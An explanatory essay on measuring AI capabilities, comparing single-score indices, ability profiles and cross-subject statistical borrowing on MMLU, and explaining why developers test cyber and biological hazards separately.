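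It is also unclear how many of the 18 scales are necessary. In the earlier version, Zhou and colleagues report that six scales predicted about as well as the full set, but in the published version they report that none of the smaller sets they tried came close to the full set in predictive or explanatory power. If six scales are enough, forecasters would still be using a profile rather than a single score, but they may not need all 18.

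The demand levels had another advantage in the comparison, because GPT-4o, a much larger model than the trained Llama model, had read every question and given it 18 ratings. When a Llama model of the same small size did the rating, predictions became moderately worse. A good further test would be to ask GPT-4o for one overall difficulty rating per question and see how much more accurate predictions are with the 18 ratings.

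### What an average of ten abilities hides

Measuring abilities separately can lose its advantage if the scores are then averaged. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) scores AI models on ten abilities based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy of human abilities, then averages the ten scores into a percentage that shows how close a model is to artificial general intelligence.

Suppose one AI model scores 60 on all ten abilities, while another scores 100 on six and 0 on the other four. Both get 60%. Now consider all the jobs that depend on exactly three of the ten abilities. There are 120 possible combinations:

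| Level the job requires on each ability | Jobs the even AI model can do | Jobs the uneven AI model can do |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 120 | 20 |
| 80 | 0 | 20 |

Although the two AI models have identical percentages, the one with the even ability profile can do six times as many of the less demanding jobs as the other, but none of the more demanding ones.

The average also gives equal weight to every ten-point gain on a single ability. If the uneven AI model's score on one missing ability rose from 0 to 50, its overall percentage would rise by five points, and it could do 35 of the less demanding jobs instead of 20. If the even AI model gained 50 points in total, spread over all ten abilities, its overall percentage would also rise by five points, but it could do no new jobs at either level.

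This is a problem with the average, not with measuring ten abilities. *Why It Matters and Why the AI Community Should Adopt It*, by the ADeLe Team, the group behind the 18 scales, argues that the ten scores themselves can't predict performance well because they aren't on general scales that also describe the demands of a task.

### Borrowing from other fields

Field scores, such as Epoch AI's indices for software engineering and mathematics, are a compromise between a single number and a detailed ability profile. A buyer who needs a model for programming should look at the software index first, especially when two models have similar general scores. But a field index uses only some of the 41 benchmarks in Epoch's general index, the ECI, so its scores are less certain.

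*LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to reduce that uncertainty. The study used answers from 4,272 AI models to 13,232 multiple-choice questions in 56 subjects of MMLU, an older benchmark of academic knowledge. Some subjects have few questions, such as college physics with 91, so a model that knows half the material could easily score five percentage points too high or too low by luck. In professional law, which has 1,534 questions, the typical error is only about one point.

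Scores in different subjects are closely related, with correlations from 0.489 to 0.991 and a median of 0.916. An AI model's results in biology and chemistry therefore help predict its ability in physics.

A simplified calculation shows how scores in other subjects can improve an estimate of ability in one. Suppose an AI model's physics test puts it at +1 standard deviation, with a typical error of 0.5. Its scores in other subjects, which have a combined correlation of 0.9 with physics, predict a physics score of +0.4, with a typical error of 0.44. The best estimate weights each source by one divided by its squared error, so the physics test gets 43% of the weight and the other subjects get 57%. The result is +0.66, with a typical error of 0.33. If the correlation were 0.5, the other subjects would get only 25% of the weight.

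Xie and colleagues let the data decide how much to borrow. They estimate an ability in each subject and a general ability together, by minimising this total:

misfit to the answers + λ × sum over subjects of √(1 − r²)

Here r is the correlation between ability in a subject and general ability across the AI models. The square root is 0 when r is 1 and grows as the subject departs from the general ranking, so a high λ discourages departures. If λ is 0, each subject's score comes from its own data alone. If λ is extremely large, every subject gets the same score, and the method becomes a one-number index. λ was chosen by repeatedly fitting part of the data and checking the fit on the rest, and an intermediate value did best.

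In simulations, where the true abilities were known, borrowing information across fields was much more accurate than scoring each field separately. One number did just as well when every field correlated with general ability at about 0.98 or more. When the lowest correlation was 0.95 or less, allowing some separation between fields gave substantially better field scores. Xie and colleagues generated the data from their own statistical model, so gains on real data may be smaller.

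Borrowing from other subjects can make a specialist harder to identify. If the AI model in the example really is at +1 in physics, the estimate of +0.66 is too low because its other scores are ordinary. Asking more physics questions would reduce the error. With ten times as many, the weight on the other subjects would fall from 57% to 12%, and the estimate would rise to +0.93.

On most MMLU subjects, the AI models ranked in almost the same order as they did on general ability. College mathematics was the clearest exception, with a rank correlation of only 0.44, and the rankings in physics and several other kinds of mathematics also differed. When Xie and colleagues forced every subject to share one score, 271 AI models fell by more than 1,000 places in the overall ranking. The choice of method therefore matters, though a large change in rank doesn't prove that either ranking is right.

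Some of the apparent specialisation may come from bad questions. In the fitted statistical model, about a fifth of the questions gave no information about ability. AI models answered only 17% of these correctly, less than the 25% they would get by guessing. Many of these questions were in abstract algebra and high-school mathematics, so they may have made mathematics look more separate from other fields than it is.

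Statistical borrowing can't detect cheating either, because if developers train an AI model on the test questions in every subject, its field scores and its general score will all be too high. Seventeen of the top 20 models came from a single series whose unusually high results people had already questioned on the leaderboard's discussion page.

The correlations may also be a poor guide to today's leading AI models. About 98% of the models sampled were community-made variants of a few base models, and half had around 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

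### When separate scores are worth the cost

The higher the correlation between two fields, the less there is to gain from measuring both. The correlations that Xie and colleagues found cover very different cases:

| Correlation between two fields | Typical error when predicting one from the other, in standard deviations | Chance that the better AI model in one field is also better in the other |
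|---|---|---|
| 0.991 | 0.13 | 96% |
| 0.916 | 0.40 | 87% |
| 0.489 | 0.87 | 66% |

A separate test would rarely change a buyer's choice if scores in the two fields have a correlation of 0.991. But with a correlation of 0.489, using scores from one field to rank two agents in the other would put them in the wrong order about a third of the time.

Even a high correlation can mislead when a new kind of AI model appears. The ADeLe Team points out that factor analysis can't find an ability that every AI model in a generation has, or that every one lacks. For example, separate reasoning scores might have seemed unnecessary before developers trained AI models to reason at length, but a profile that included them could have shown the change.

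But giving each AI model more scores requires more data. The original version of the ECI had about five benchmark results for each of the 255 numbers it estimated. A version with ten abilities per AI model, plus ten weights and a difficulty per benchmark, would have to estimate 2,208 numbers from the same 1,324 results. Researchers would need extra assumptions to choose one set of estimates, as they did for the four-scale version of the ECI.

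Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by having each AI model answer thousands of individual questions, but they had only around 300 questions for the curve that measures understanding of other minds. They also left out navigation, images and robotics. Since they kept only questions with answers an automated judge could check reliably, their results provide little evidence about long projects or open-ended work.

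Researchers don't agree on which abilities to measure, either. The OECD and Google DeepMind have each published a list, and the OECD relies on experts to assign levels to AI models. The ADeLe team thinks the initial list matters less than whether researchers check its predictions against real results. That is reasonable for forecasting, but if several lists predict equally well, we can't tell from their accuracy which one describes the abilities AI models really have.

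### Why developers test hazards separately

OpenAI and Anthropic decide whether an AI model is dangerous by testing its cyber, biological and research abilities separately, with thresholds for each, rather than by using a general score. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, its highest level, for cyber capability. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1, a threshold for help with known chemical or biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns novel ones.

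On version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, these two AI models were only a point apart. No one could have inferred from their scores which thresholds the models had crossed. The two findings can't show which model is more dangerous overall, because they concern different hazards and each company defines its own thresholds.

A small chance of a wrong forecast is acceptable for most purchases, but it may not be for a serious hazard. Suppose the threshold for cyber ability is one standard deviation above average, and an AI model's general score is exactly average. If general and cyber scores correlate at 0.9, the model has about a 1% chance of being over the threshold. At 0.7, the chance is 8%, or about four in fifty such models. A developer who ran cyber tests only on models with high general scores would miss all four.

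A detailed ability profile might help developers decide what to test first, but it is a poor substitute for testing, because the most dangerous tasks are likely to be harder than most questions in the existing data and to require many steps with tools. An AI model that can plan an attack may still be unable to carry it out, and the only safe way for developers to find out is to let it try in a secure simulation.
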